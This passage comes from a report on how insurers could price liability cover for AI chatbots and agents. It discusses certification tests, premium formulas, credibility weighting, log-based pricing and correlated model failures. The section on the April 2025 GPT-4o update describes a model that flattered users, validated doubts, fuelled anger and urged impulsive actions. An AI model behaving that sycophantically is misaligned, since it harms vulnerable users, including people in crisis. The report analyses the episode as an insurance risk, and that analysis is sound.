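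Passing shows that a system met certain requirements when it was tested, but not how often it fails. If AIUC had divided its 5,835 tests of ElevenLabs' voice agents evenly among the 14 risk categories, each category would have had about 417. Even if the agents had passed them all, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate in each category at about 0.7%, or 7,000 failures in a million similar conversations. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes AIUC's simulations as adversarial. If so, the bound would apply mainly to attacks, and insurers could learn little from it about how often the agents fail with ordinary customers.

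The certificate can also cover less than a buyer assumes. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification chooses which system to submit. Its customers may use a different version with other tools. For safety and society, a company can satisfy some requirements with documents alone. Since harmful advice is a safety problem, an underwriter should check which of those requirements AIUC tested. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

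The larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company under review chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

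AIUC's founders reply that their own insurance business will lose money if they certify unsafe agents. This argument is reasonable, but would be stronger if AIUC carried the risk itself. Proeve reports that Beazley, a large insurer, backs the policies. In that case, Beazley would pay most claims, unless its contract passes some of them back to AIUC. AIUC would still suffer if Beazley raised its prices or withdrew, but probably only after several bad years, whereas it earns money from certificates and policies straight away.

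Insurance Thought Leadership also quotes a June 2026 report in which Gallagher Re concluded that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Proeve has seen no public demonstration that better test scores lead to fewer or cheaper claims. AIUC could supply some of that evidence by publishing how many tests it ran in each category, how many the agents failed, and later how many claims followed. An outside tester could then repeat a sample of the tests with new conversations. Without such evidence, an underwriter can treat an AIUC-1 certificate as a sign that a company takes some care, but has little basis for deciding how large a discount to give.

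## Turning the evidence into a premium

Testing gives an underwriter a rough idea of how often a chatbot fails. The premium also depends on how many people use it, what they use it for, how many failures lead to claims and what those claims cost. The underwriter has to get most of this information from other companies.

### What the underwriter needs to observe

| Observation | Part of the price it affects | Who holds it |
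|---|---|---|
| Traffic: number and length of conversations | Exposure | Deployer, and the developer of a rented model |
| Use: what people ask about | Frequency and severity | Deployer |
| Users' age and vulnerability | Frequency and severity of injury claims | Deployer, if anyone |
| Failures in tests | Frequency | Deployer or outside tester |
| Incident and complaint logs | Share of failures that become claims, and their cost | Deployer |
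| Safeguards, such as filters that check replies | Frequency, and any discount | Deployer, and the developer for its own filters |
| Handoff to a human | Frequency and severity | Deployer |

The deployer holds nearly all of this evidence, and it also wants a low premium. Developers could provide a check on what it reports. Trout and colleagues want insurers to form partnerships with developers, as cyber insurers have done with cloud companies. A developer can see which model version a customer uses, whether the customer has switched off the content filter and how often the filter blocks a request. It could also report, without revealing any conversation, that a shop's customer-service chatbot had started giving financial advice.

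Some of the information may not exist. A retailer has little reason to ask shoppers their age, and a company whose companion app accepts any birth date doesn't know how many of its users are children. Records of what an AI system did can also be poor. Li argues in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents' risks are hard to price because audit trails are thin and agents' behavior varies from one run to the next.

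Most insurers don't ask for much of this yet. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, technology companies can buy an ordinary professional policy with an AI clause added, and the insurer sets the price from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a payroll software company. Cowbell, a cyber insurance agency, went a little further in July 2026 by adding AI-specific factors to its ratings.

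### One formula for the whole price

Trout and colleagues combine the evidence in one formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give expected claims. The next two adjust for the system's design and the industry that uses it. The accumulation loading raises the premium to allow for a single fault hitting many customers at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin makes the margin a share of the premium, so expected claims of $65 and a margin of 35% give a premium of $100.

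Early cyber insurers used similar arithmetic. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied insurers' filings with American states between 2007 and 2017. One policy for small businesses assumed a 0.20% chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. A 35% profit load brought the premium to $153. Every customer paid the same, whatever its industry or security.

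The terms in the chatbot formula rest on very uneven evidence:

| Term | Proposed source | Evidence for a chatbot today |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Incident records, the cost of similar human mistakes, red teaming | Fair for refunds, poor for deaths and defamation |
| Probability | Performance evaluations, until claims records mature | Good for common failures, poor for the share that become claims |
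| Exposure | A direct count of AI use | Exact, if someone shares the count |
| System | Autonomy, human oversight, safeguards | Mostly judgment |
| Sector | Type of business | Judgment, helped by ordinary liability claims |
| Accumulation loading | Models of shared failures | Judgment |
| Profit margin | The insurer's own choice | Known |

Using the cost of human mistakes to estimate the cost of chatbot mistakes works well for simple losses. Moffatt's award against Air Canada was mainly the difference in fares, and it would probably have been the same if an employee had given the wrong advice. The method works less well for companion apps, because there is no comparable case of an employee talking to a lonely teenager every night for months.

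To calculate the probability term, the insurer also has to estimate the share of failures that become claims, because a performance evaluation counts only the failures.

An insurer can count the same safeguard twice in the system term. Suppose a filter stops half of a chatbot's wrong refund promises, and testers measure a 0.2% failure rate with the filter on. That rate already reflects the filter, so an insurer that also takes 25% off the premium for having one will undercharge. A discount makes more sense for things the test didn't measure, such as how quickly the deployer corrects a bad reply after a complaint.

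Trout and colleagues point out that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. Cyber insurers can check their discounts against claims. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) compared outside scans of about 62,000 companies' computer systems with more than 1,000 cyber claims. Based on the scans alone, the worst-rated fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to have a claim as the best-rated fifth. But the scans barely predicted differences in risk among the other 80%, and companies with the best visible security did not have materially fewer claims than those with merely good security. If chatbots follow the same pattern, insurers should charge the worst deployers more but have little reason to give the best ones a large discount. Insurers can't check this until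 they have enough chatbot claims for a similar study.

Multiplying uncertain terms makes the final error much larger than the error in any single term. Suppose the insurer knows the exposure exactly and is probably right to within a factor of two on each of the other five terms above the line. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is probably right to within a factor of about 4.7 (2^√5). If all five terms are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because an insurer that wants to win a customer may lean towards the low end of every estimate.

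The cyber filings gave underwriters plenty of room to do this. One insurer multiplied its base rate by as many as eleven factors, including several for the quality of the customer's controls. Another let the underwriter choose any factor from 0.80 to 0.90 for a customer with a well-kept security policy. If five factors each allowed that much choice, one underwriter could charge 80% more than another with identical information. The base rates were uncertain too. One insurer admitted in its filing that limited data had "constrained the traditional actuarial methods". Another had developed its rates "by analyzing the rates of the main competitors", which Romanosky and colleagues interpret as using someone else's guess.

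### A price for the retailer's chatbot

The retailer from the testing example measured a failure rate of 0.2% in 3,000 test conversations. Suppose it wants a policy with a $2 million limit and, for now, no retention. The other figures are invented:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | | 2,000,000 |
| Material failures | 0.2% of conversations | 4,000 |
| Ordinary claims | 0.5% of failures | 20 |
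| Cost of ordinary claims | $1,500 each | $30,000 |
| Cost of a group claim | 1% chance of $2 million | $20,000 |
| Expected claims | | $50,000 |

The group claim might be a lawsuit on behalf of thousands of customers who all relied on the same wrong refund rule. The insurer expects only one such claim in a hundred years, but it makes up 40% of the expected cost of claims.

The 95% interval for the failure rate ran from about 0.07% to 0.44%, so test uncertainty alone puts the cost of ordinary claims anywhere from $11,000 to $65,000. A test ten times as large, with the same failure rate, would narrow that range to between about $22,500 and $39,000. The other assumptions matter at least as much, and a larger test wouldn't improve them:

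| Assumption changed | Range tried | Expected claims in total |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.07% to 0.44% | $31,000 to $85,000 |
| Failures that become claims | 0.1% to 2% | $26,000 to $140,000 |
| Average cost of a claim | $500 to $5,000 | $30,000 to $120,000 |
| Chance of a group claim | 0.2% to 5% | $34,000 to $130,000 |

The retailer can help with the second and third rows. If its chatbot has been running for a year, its complaint log should record how many customers demanded money and how much they received. That year of complaints would probably be more useful to the underwriter than another 27,000 test conversations. The last row is much harder to estimate because no single retailer has enough history to show whether a group claim happens once in 20 years or once in 500.

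The insurer then adds a loading for expenses and profit. If the loading is 35% of the premium, the retailer pays $50,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $77,000, which is just under four cents a conversation. In an ordinary year the insurer would pay about $30,000 in claims and have $47,000 left for expenses and profit. Even if it saved all of that, it would need more than 40 such years to pay for one group claim. It therefore needs many similar customers, or capital from investors who expect a return.

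*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes a loading that includes the cost of that capital:

Premium = 1.05 × expected claims + 0.3 × average claims in the worst 5% of years + $50

One in five of the retailer's worst years would include the group claim, so claims across all its worst years would average about $440,000. The formula then gives a premium of about $185,000, more than twice the earlier figure, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The loading of 0.3 is also a choice. In the paper's simulations, premiums with that loading covered claims and administrative costs only 23.8% of the time, without outside capital or reinsurance. With a loading of 1.0, they did so 79.8% of the time, but fewer customers were willing to buy.

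With the $25,000 retention from earlier examples, the retailer would pay all 20 ordinary claims itself, provided the policy treated them as separate losses. The insurer's expected cost would fall to 1% of $1,975,000, or $19,750. The whole price would then depend on the chance of a group claim, which 3,000 test conversations do little to establish. The test would still help the retailer budget for small claims and find the faults that could lead to a large one.

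### A price for a companion app

Suppose a companion app has 200,000 users and 20 million conversations a year, and one conversation in 100 involves someone in crisis. That is 200,000 crisis conversations a year. If 8% of them get an undesired reply, as in the earlier test example, the app gives about 16,000 such replies a year.

The insurer now has to guess how many of these replies lead to a death, a lawsuit and a payment. The invented rates used earlier for serious injuries were one injury for every 40,000 undesired replies, one claim for every ten injuries, and three payments of $5 million for every ten claims. If the same rates applied to deaths, the insurer would expect 0.4 deaths, 0.04 lawsuits and 0.012 payments a year, which comes to $60,000 a year in payments. If each lawsuit also costs $1 million to defend, win or lose, legal costs add $40,000 a year.

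| Uncertainty | Expected payments, before legal costs |
|---|---|
| Test result: 5% to 12% of replies undesired | $37,500 to $90,000 |
| All three guessed rates a third as high, or three times as high | $2,200 to $1.6 million |

The test result was one of several uncertainties of similar size in the retailer's premium, but the companion app's premium depends almost entirely on guesses about deaths and lawsuits. An underwriter could test the app perfectly and still have no good reason to charge $60,000 rather than $600,000.

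Claims experience would take a long time to improve the estimate. At the middle estimate, the app would have one payment about every 83 years. At the highest, which is 27 times as costly, the app would still have a 72% chance of going a year without one. The insurer would therefore learn very little from one year without a payment, and ten years of records would cover many versions of the chatbot. The insurer would learn faster by pooling claims from many apps.

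Insurers also need to price higher limits differently for a companion app than for cyber insurance. In one cyber rate schedule reproduced by Romanosky and colleagues, a $5 million limit cost about three times as much as a $1 million limit, because most claims were too small to reach the higher layers. If the companion app's typical payment is $5 million, raising the limit from $1 million to $5 million makes the insurer's payments five times as large. Some cyber insurers took the multipliers they use to price higher limits from other professional policies, and a companion-app insurer that did the same could badly undercharge for those limits.

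### Revenue, users or conversations

A good exposure unit rises in step with expected claims, and the insurer can verify it. Suppose the retailer has revenue of $400 million and a million people use its chatbot, while the companion app has revenue of $10 million. With expected claims of $50,000 for the retailer and $100,000 for the app, including its legal costs, the rates would be:

| Exposure unit | Retailer | Companion app |
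|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of revenue | $0.13 | $10.00 |
| One user | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| One conversation | $0.025 | $0.005 |

Revenue is the worst of the three units here, since the app needs a rate 80 times as high as the retailer's. But none of the units allows an insurer to charge both companies the same rate. Even a rate per conversation would have to differ, because most of the app's chats are harmless and its risk is concentrated among a small number of vulnerable people. The insurer has to put retailers and companion apps in separate classes and then choose a unit for each.

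The number of conversations is a good basis for the retailer's premium, because the chatbot could misquote a refund in any of them. For the companion app, the number of users in each age group is probably better. A death claim concerns one person, however many conversations that person had, and a chat that continues for months might count as a single conversation. Counting the text the model processes would account for the length of a chat, but it would make a talkative model look riskier than a brief one that gave the same advice.

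Revenue is still useful, since it was the strongest single predictor of claims in Gallagher Re's cyber study. The number of internet addresses a company used came second and had surprisingly little correlation with revenue, so the two together predicted more than either alone. In *Beyond Revenue*, Pocock, Poynter and Dyson likewise found that measures of a company's online presence added information beyond its revenue, industry and country.

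Cyber criminals may prefer rich targets, but a retailer's wealth doesn't make its chatbot misquote prices more often. A rich retailer is more attractive to sue, though, and can pay a larger settlement. An insurer could therefore use the number of conversations to estimate how many ordinary claims a retailer will have, and revenue to estimate how large a group claim could become.

Revenue is also easy to check in a company's accounts. A conversation count comes from the deployer's own logs, and the deployer can lower it by treating a customer who returns after an hour as continuing the same conversation, so the policy should define when a conversation ends. The insurer can charge a provisional premium and adjust it at the end of the year, as workers' compensation insurers commonly do once they know the actual payroll. This adjustment would protect the insurer if a chatbot's traffic doubled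 after the policy began.

### Blending a customer's record with its class

After a year, the insurer has some claims from the retailer and has to decide how much they should change its price. Actuaries have studied this problem for more than a century. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* traces it to a 1914 paper by Mowbray, who asked how much payroll an insurer needs to observe before it can trust a rate. In 1918 Whitney proposed a weighted average, which Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* writes as:

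New rate = Z × customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z is the credibility of the customer's record, from 0 for an uninformative record to 1 for one the insurer can trust completely.

Suppose similar retailers average ten claims per million conversations. This retailer had 12 claims in 2 million conversations, or six per million. Its claim rate is 40% below the average, but that may only be luck.

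One traditional method sets a number of claims at which a record is fully credible. If the insurer wants the observed number to be within 5% of the true average 95% of the time, and claims arrive independently, it needs (1.96 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,537 claims. For a smaller record, Z is the square root of the ratio of its claims to that number. With 12 claims, Z is √(12 ÷ 1,537), or about 0.09. The new rate is 0.09 × 6 + 0.91 × 10, or about 9.6 claims per million, so the retailer's much better record lowers its rate by less than 4%.

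A second method, named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, also considers how much customers really differ. If all retailers' chatbots are about equally safe, a good year is probably luck. If some are much safer than others, a good year is better evidence. The weight is:

Z = n ÷ (n + K)

Here n is the exposure, and K is the random variance in a typical customer's claims divided by the variance in true rates between customers. Suppose true rates among retailers have a standard deviation of five claims per million conversations, and so a variance of 25. If claims arrive independently, the random variance for a million conversations is about ten, the same as the average number of claims. K is then 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4 million conversations, and Z is 2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.83. The new rate is about 6.7 claims per million, a reduction of a third.

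The two methods give very different discounts from the same 12 claims. The second makes better use of the evidence if the insurer knows how much retailers differ, but chatbot insurers don't yet know this. If the standard deviation were one claim per million instead of five, Z would fall to 0.17 and the new rate would be 9.3. Chatbots built on the same model can have very different failure rates, which is a reason to give a customer's own record more weight. But an insurer needs claims from many retailers to estimate how much more.

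Estimating the cost of claims takes more data than estimating their number. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times their average, the traditional standard for total cost rises tenfold, to about 15,400 claims. The insurer might therefore give some weight to the retailer's number of claims but keep using the class average for their cost.

Both methods also assume that the customer's future will resemble its past. If the retailer replaced its model in June, claims from the first half of the year partly reflect a chatbot it no longer uses. The insurer could count only the exposure since the change, which reduces Z, or test the new version and give the old record less weight. A new insurer may have no class average at all. It would have to guess one, and with only 12 claims, the blended estimate would still depend mostly on that guess.

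### Pricing from errors and action logs

Researchers have tried to price AI directly from its behavior. In an early attempt, Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, modelled a system that tests patients for Covid-19:

Loss = number of users × (loss from wrong diagnoses + loss from uncertainty about the AI)

Ge and Zhu assigned a cost to each of the two ways a diagnosis can be wrong. Under their assumptions, a false positive costs $216 in lost work and a false negative costs about $4,700, mostly because the patient infects other people. A chatbot's mistakes don't fall into two types that can each be given a single cost.

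The model also leaves out how many users are infected. If the system makes each kind of error 10% of the time, the formula gives a loss of $490 per user before the uncertainty term. With the same error rates but only 2% of users infected, the loss is about $30 because false negatives are rare. An insurer would make the same mistake with the retailer if it ignored how few customers ask about product safety. Ge and Zhu also assume that uncertainty about AI shrinks steadily, so premiums fall over time, but each new chatbot model can bring some of that uncertainty back.

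*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses the log of what an AI agent did for a particular customer on a particular task. Its method has four steps:

1. Sort each action in the log into a type, such as reading a file, sending a message, moving money or deleting data.
2. Score each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, how early it came and how clearly the log could prove that it caused a loss. The first score multiplies the rest, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.
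3. Combine the scores, giving 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the average of the riskiest fifth.
4. Convert the result into a probability of failure, and multiply it by what the insurer would have to pay.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs some software and then alters a live database without a trial run. Six of its ten actions only read files and add no risk. The change to the database accounts for nearly all of the risk. The estimated chance of failure is 22%, with $29,200 at stake, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. With the loading for bad years, the premium for this task is $12,324.

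The researchers then simulated a portfolio of 25,000 tasks with four types of customer. When every customer paid the same price, the average pricing error was $17,700 per task. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, while financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. Pricing from the logs reduced the average error to $569.

That improvement is weak evidence about real logs, because the simulation first chose each task's true chance of failure and then generated the log's risk scores from that number, with some noise added. The resulting estimates ranked tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948 between the estimated and true order. The result does show how badly a single price can fit customers with very different amounts at stake.

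Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the method scored 0.637 at telling failed tasks from successful ones. This is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A neural network trained on the order of the agent's actions reached only 0.676, which suggests that the logs contained limited information. The paper attributes the method's score to a simple calibration, without which it scored 0.548. But this kind of rescaling either preserves the order of the risk scores or reverses it, so it couldn't produce that improvement alone.

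The logs recorded whether the agent completed its task, but not whether anyone had a claim. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the way the researchers applied their rules but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, which are largely judgment. The researchers assume that an average claim from web and support work costs $13,400, while the only chatbot case among their published examples is Air Canada's, at $812.

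More accurate prices also did not change the losses themselves. In a separate exercise, the researchers used 1,000 real coding logs to calculate what would happen if someone intervened whenever the expected saving was greater than the cost. Interventions would occur in 18.8% of tasks and reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, again based on the paper's own estimates of loss.

### Why pricing from logs needs a limited role

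The paper also has a theorem about how much experience an insurer needs before pricing from logs reliably beats a single price. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of past tasks is:

n ≈ B⁴R⁴d ÷ Δ²

B is the largest possible loss on one task, R limits the size of the measurements taken from each log, d is the number of those measurements, and Δ is how much they could improve the price if the insurer had unlimited data. The more kinds of behavior an insurer has to track, the more past tasks it needs data from. A defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a maximum number of actions, keeps d bounded, while d has no upper bound for an agent that can do anything.

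The theorem gives conditions under which there is enough data. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't prove an open-ended agent is impossible to price. An insurer could compress any log into a few numbers, but would struggle to explain to a customer which activities the premium covered. The theorem also assumes that tasks are independent, which they aren't if one model update changes them all.

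The idea of a limited role also applies well to conversation. If a retailer's chatbot handles only orders, refunds and product safety, an insurer can compare its conversations and estimate a failure rate and claim cost for each topic. People can talk to a companion app about anything, so it is much closer to the open-ended agent. If a chatbot can issue refunds or change bookings, the insurer can also price those actions using the chatbot's logs.

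The paper's method for scoring actions doesn't work for chatbot replies. It gives sending an external message 0.80 out of 1 for being hard to undo, whatever the message says, so a parcel update and dangerous medical advice would get the same score on the most important measure. The method also discounts losses that come only from advice, because their cause is harder to prove, but most chatbots do harm through advice. An insurer would have to score the content of each reply, which requires a reliable grader.

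An insurer would need to recalibrate the method for each kind of work. In coding, many risky actions in an agent's log suggest that something has gone wrong. But in a small trial on customer-service tasks, an agent could fail because a rule prevented it from acting, so a log with few risky actions could also be a bad sign.

A chatbot with a limited role also has to stay within it in practice. If the retailer's chatbot will discuss a customer's medication when asked, its real role is wider than the one on the application form. The insurer could cover replies about orders, refunds and product safety at a premium based on the test, require the retailer to make the chatbot decline other subjects, and ask for a new test before the retailer adds a subject.

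## Allowing for one model failure that hits many policyholders

An insurer with thousands of customers like the retailer can pay one customer's rare group claim out of the others' premiums, but only if the customers' losses are largely independent.

An insurer can predict the average loss across many customers more closely when their losses are independent. The standard deviation measures how far a typical year's loss is from the average. If one customer's loss has a standard deviation of σ, the average loss across N independent customers has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √N. The retailer's 1% chance of a $2 million group claim gives its yearly loss a standard deviation of about $200,000, four times its expected claims. Across 10,000 independent retailers like it, the average loss would typically be within about $2,000 of the expected $50,000, so the insurer could predict its total claims closely.

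Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Car insurers face it when hail damages cars across a town. Chatbot insurers could face it on a much larger scale, because otherwise unrelated companies use the same few models.

### How concentrated the market is

The estimate that three developers are behind more than 80% of deployments is already out of date. The newest figures come from Menlo Ventures' report *2026* (2026). The venture capital firm, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed almost 400 American business decision-makers in September. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article about the survey, reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on renting language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%.

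The three developers' combined share therefore rose from 88% to 95%, but the risk to an insurer rose faster. The chance that two randomly chosen dollars of this spending went to the same developer rose from about 28% in 2025 to about 41% now.

In another survey, reported in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, OpenAI leads instead, with about 56% of spending. The 100 chief information officers surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The same three companies would still have 89% between them.

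Spending is an imperfect guide to which models chatbots use, since programming tools are the largest business use of AI. Open models, which anyone can download, receive only 4% of American companies' spending on models but process 19% of the text, because they are cheap. A shop with a simple customer-service chatbot may well choose one. Because every deployer has its own copy of a downloaded model, no developer can change them all overnight. That removes one kind of shared failure, but it also prevents the developer from quickly repairing a flaw in every copy.

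Deployers can also share a supplier other than the developer. Trout and colleagues describe a security flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software and could have exposed customer records. A company that sells the same refund chatbot to 500 shops could also spread a bad setting to all of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took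 about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the company's later estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania also held in April, about 350,000 of those people were in a state where an overly agreeable chatbot could be dangerous.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later suspected that several changes had combined badly, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement.

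An underwriter would have had little chance of predicting this. A customer's test results from March would have come from a different version of the chatbot, and its complaint log would have been slow to show the problem because users enjoyed being flattered. OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and had given too little detail about the changes in its release notes.

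The quick reversal would have limited ordinary claims. If an update makes a chatbot's failures ten times as common for five days, the year's failures rise by only about 12%. If nobody notices for six months, they rise to 5.5 times the usual number. A fast repair helps much less with the worst injuries, because restoring the old model doesn't undo a suicide attempt.

OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT and doesn't show that chatbots built by other companies changed too. A deployer can often avoid sudden updates by using a fixed, dated version of a model. But when the developer retires that version, many deployers have to move to a new one at about the same time.

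### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An insurer could try to reduce accumulation risk by covering deployers that use different models. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes, and research suggests that they often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to share wrong answers, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

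Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why switching to a different family of models may achieve little. The chance that two models both make an error is:

Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that figure only to 8.2%.

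In their experiment, 15 open models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

An insurer also needs to know how often all the models fail together, and comparing them in pairs can underestimate this. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as a standard formula predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key could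 also make it look as if every model had failed a problem.

None of these studies tested how chatbots treat customers. If a shop's refund page is outdated, only that shop's chatbot will give wrong answers because of it, whichever model it uses, so many of its failures should be independent of those at other shops. A companion app's response to a user's delusion depends much more on the model.

The studies also measure mistakes that models make all the time, not sudden changes like a bad update. Two developers are unlikely to release the same bad update in the same week, so spreading customers across developers still helps. Trout and colleagues add that most companies building on these models keep a backup from another developer. But a backup usually takes over when the main model stops answering, so a model that keeps giving fluent but wrong answers may never trigger the switch.

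### What a shared failure does to the average

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for this problem. In most years, each policy has its own independent loss. With probability q, a shared failure occurs and every policy has a shock loss instead. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) approaches:

q(1 − q) × (average shock loss − average ordinary loss)²

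The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, so selling more of them can't reduce this part of the risk.

Suppose an insurer has a thousand policies, each with an expected loss of $50,000 in an ordinary year. Each year there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that instead costs $1 million per policy. The average expected loss per policy is 0.99 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $59,500, so the accumulation loading for expected claims alone is only 19%. But the insurer expects to pay about $50 million in an ordinary year and $1 billion in a year with a shared failure.

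The formula gives a standard deviation of about $94,500 per policy. If each policy's ordinary loss varies as much as the retailer's, the effect of adding policies is:

| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss without a shared failure | With a 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $96,600 |
| 1,000 | $6,300 | $94,700 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $94,500 |

With the 35% loading from the previous section, the thousand policies bring in about $92 million a year, so the insurer would need another $908 million in capital to survive a shock year. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital for a loss expected once in 200 years, which would include this one, expected once in 100. If investors want an 8% return on that capital, it costs about $73 million a year, or $73,000 per policy, which is more than the policy's entire expected loss.

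These results depend on the probability of a shared failure, which nobody knows. The expected loss per policy is $51,900 if that probability is 0.2% and $97,500 if it is 5%. The GPT-4o update shows that such changes happen, but insurers can infer almost nothing from one episode about how often they would cost $1 million per customer.

Spreading the thousand policies evenly across three developers would help if the developers failed independently. A failure at one developer would cost about $367 million instead of $1 billion, although the chance of at least one failure would rise to about 3% a year. The standard deviation would fall to about $55,000 per policy, still far more than the $6,300 the insurer would face without shared failures.

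### One court ruling, many claims

One appeal ruling on an unsettled question of liability can raise the cost of claims against many deployers at once, even if no model has changed. Insuring deployers that use models from different developers does not protect an insurer from this.

A ruling can also affect policies the insurer has already sold. Suppose it doubles the cost of claims across the thousand policies, adding $50 million a year. If the insurer still has five years' worth of claims to pay, the ruling costs it $250 million, and it can't raise the premiums it charged for those years. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

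Selling in several countries spreads some of this risk, since a German ruling doesn't bind an American court. Trout and colleagues also hope that a widely used safety standard would make rulings more predictable by giving courts a settled idea of reasonable care. They acknowledge that certification alone would almost never decide an American negligence case. A legislature could give certified companies a defence, but that might lock a weak or outdated standard into law.

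### Excluding upstream failures

Insurers can refuse to cover failures that come from the developer's model. Trout and colleagues call this the most workable approach for now, and they list hallucinations, systemic defects and outages among the failures to exclude. That would leave a deployer with much less cover than it probably thought it was buying, because cover for hallucinations is one of the things insurers advertise most about AI policies.

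It would also be hard to enforce. To trace a wrong refund promise, an investigator could put the customer's question to the same model without the deployer's instructions or documents. The investigator would then have to check the information the chatbot had retrieved, the deployer's instructions and any extra training the deployer had given the model. If the model makes the mistake on average once in 500 attempts, there is a 37% chance that 500 repeats would not reproduce it. The developer may also have retired that version by then.

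Trout and colleagues concede that the exclusion is "effectively unenforceable" unless deployers keep detailed logs, and that few claims will be large enough to justify the investigation. American courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so an insurer without evidence may have to pay anyway. If the evidence points to the model, the deployer has to seek compensation from the developer, whose contract may limit its liability to a year's fees.

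A narrower exclusion would be easier to apply. It could remove cover only for replies from a model version that its developer has publicly withdrawn because of its behavior. This exclusion would have applied after OpenAI's rollback but wouldn't apply to an ordinary hallucination. However, it would give developers a reason to withdraw bad versions quietly, since an announcement could leave their customers without cover.

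### Capping shared losses and tracking models

A cap on payouts for shared failures leaves deployers with some protection. If the insurer in the example paid at most $100,000 per policy for such a failure, a shock year would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion. The expected loss would be $50,500 per policy, and the standard deviation from shared failures would fall from $94,500 to about $5,000. Each deployer would bear the other $900,000 in a shock year, which could bankrupt a small one. The policy would also have to define a shared failure, which raises the same problem of proof as an exclusion does.

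An ordinary annual limit wouldn't help in this case. It stops one customer from claiming repeatedly, but the $1 billion comes from a thousand customers claiming $1 million each.

Insurers could also record which model, version and backup each customer uses, and cap the total cover they sell to customers that depend on any one developer. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same providers. The records would need frequent updates, since Google's share of spending fell by more than half in a year. Some customers may not know which model they use if they buy a finished chatbot from a vendor that switches models. An insurer could require the vendor to disclose this as a condition of cover.

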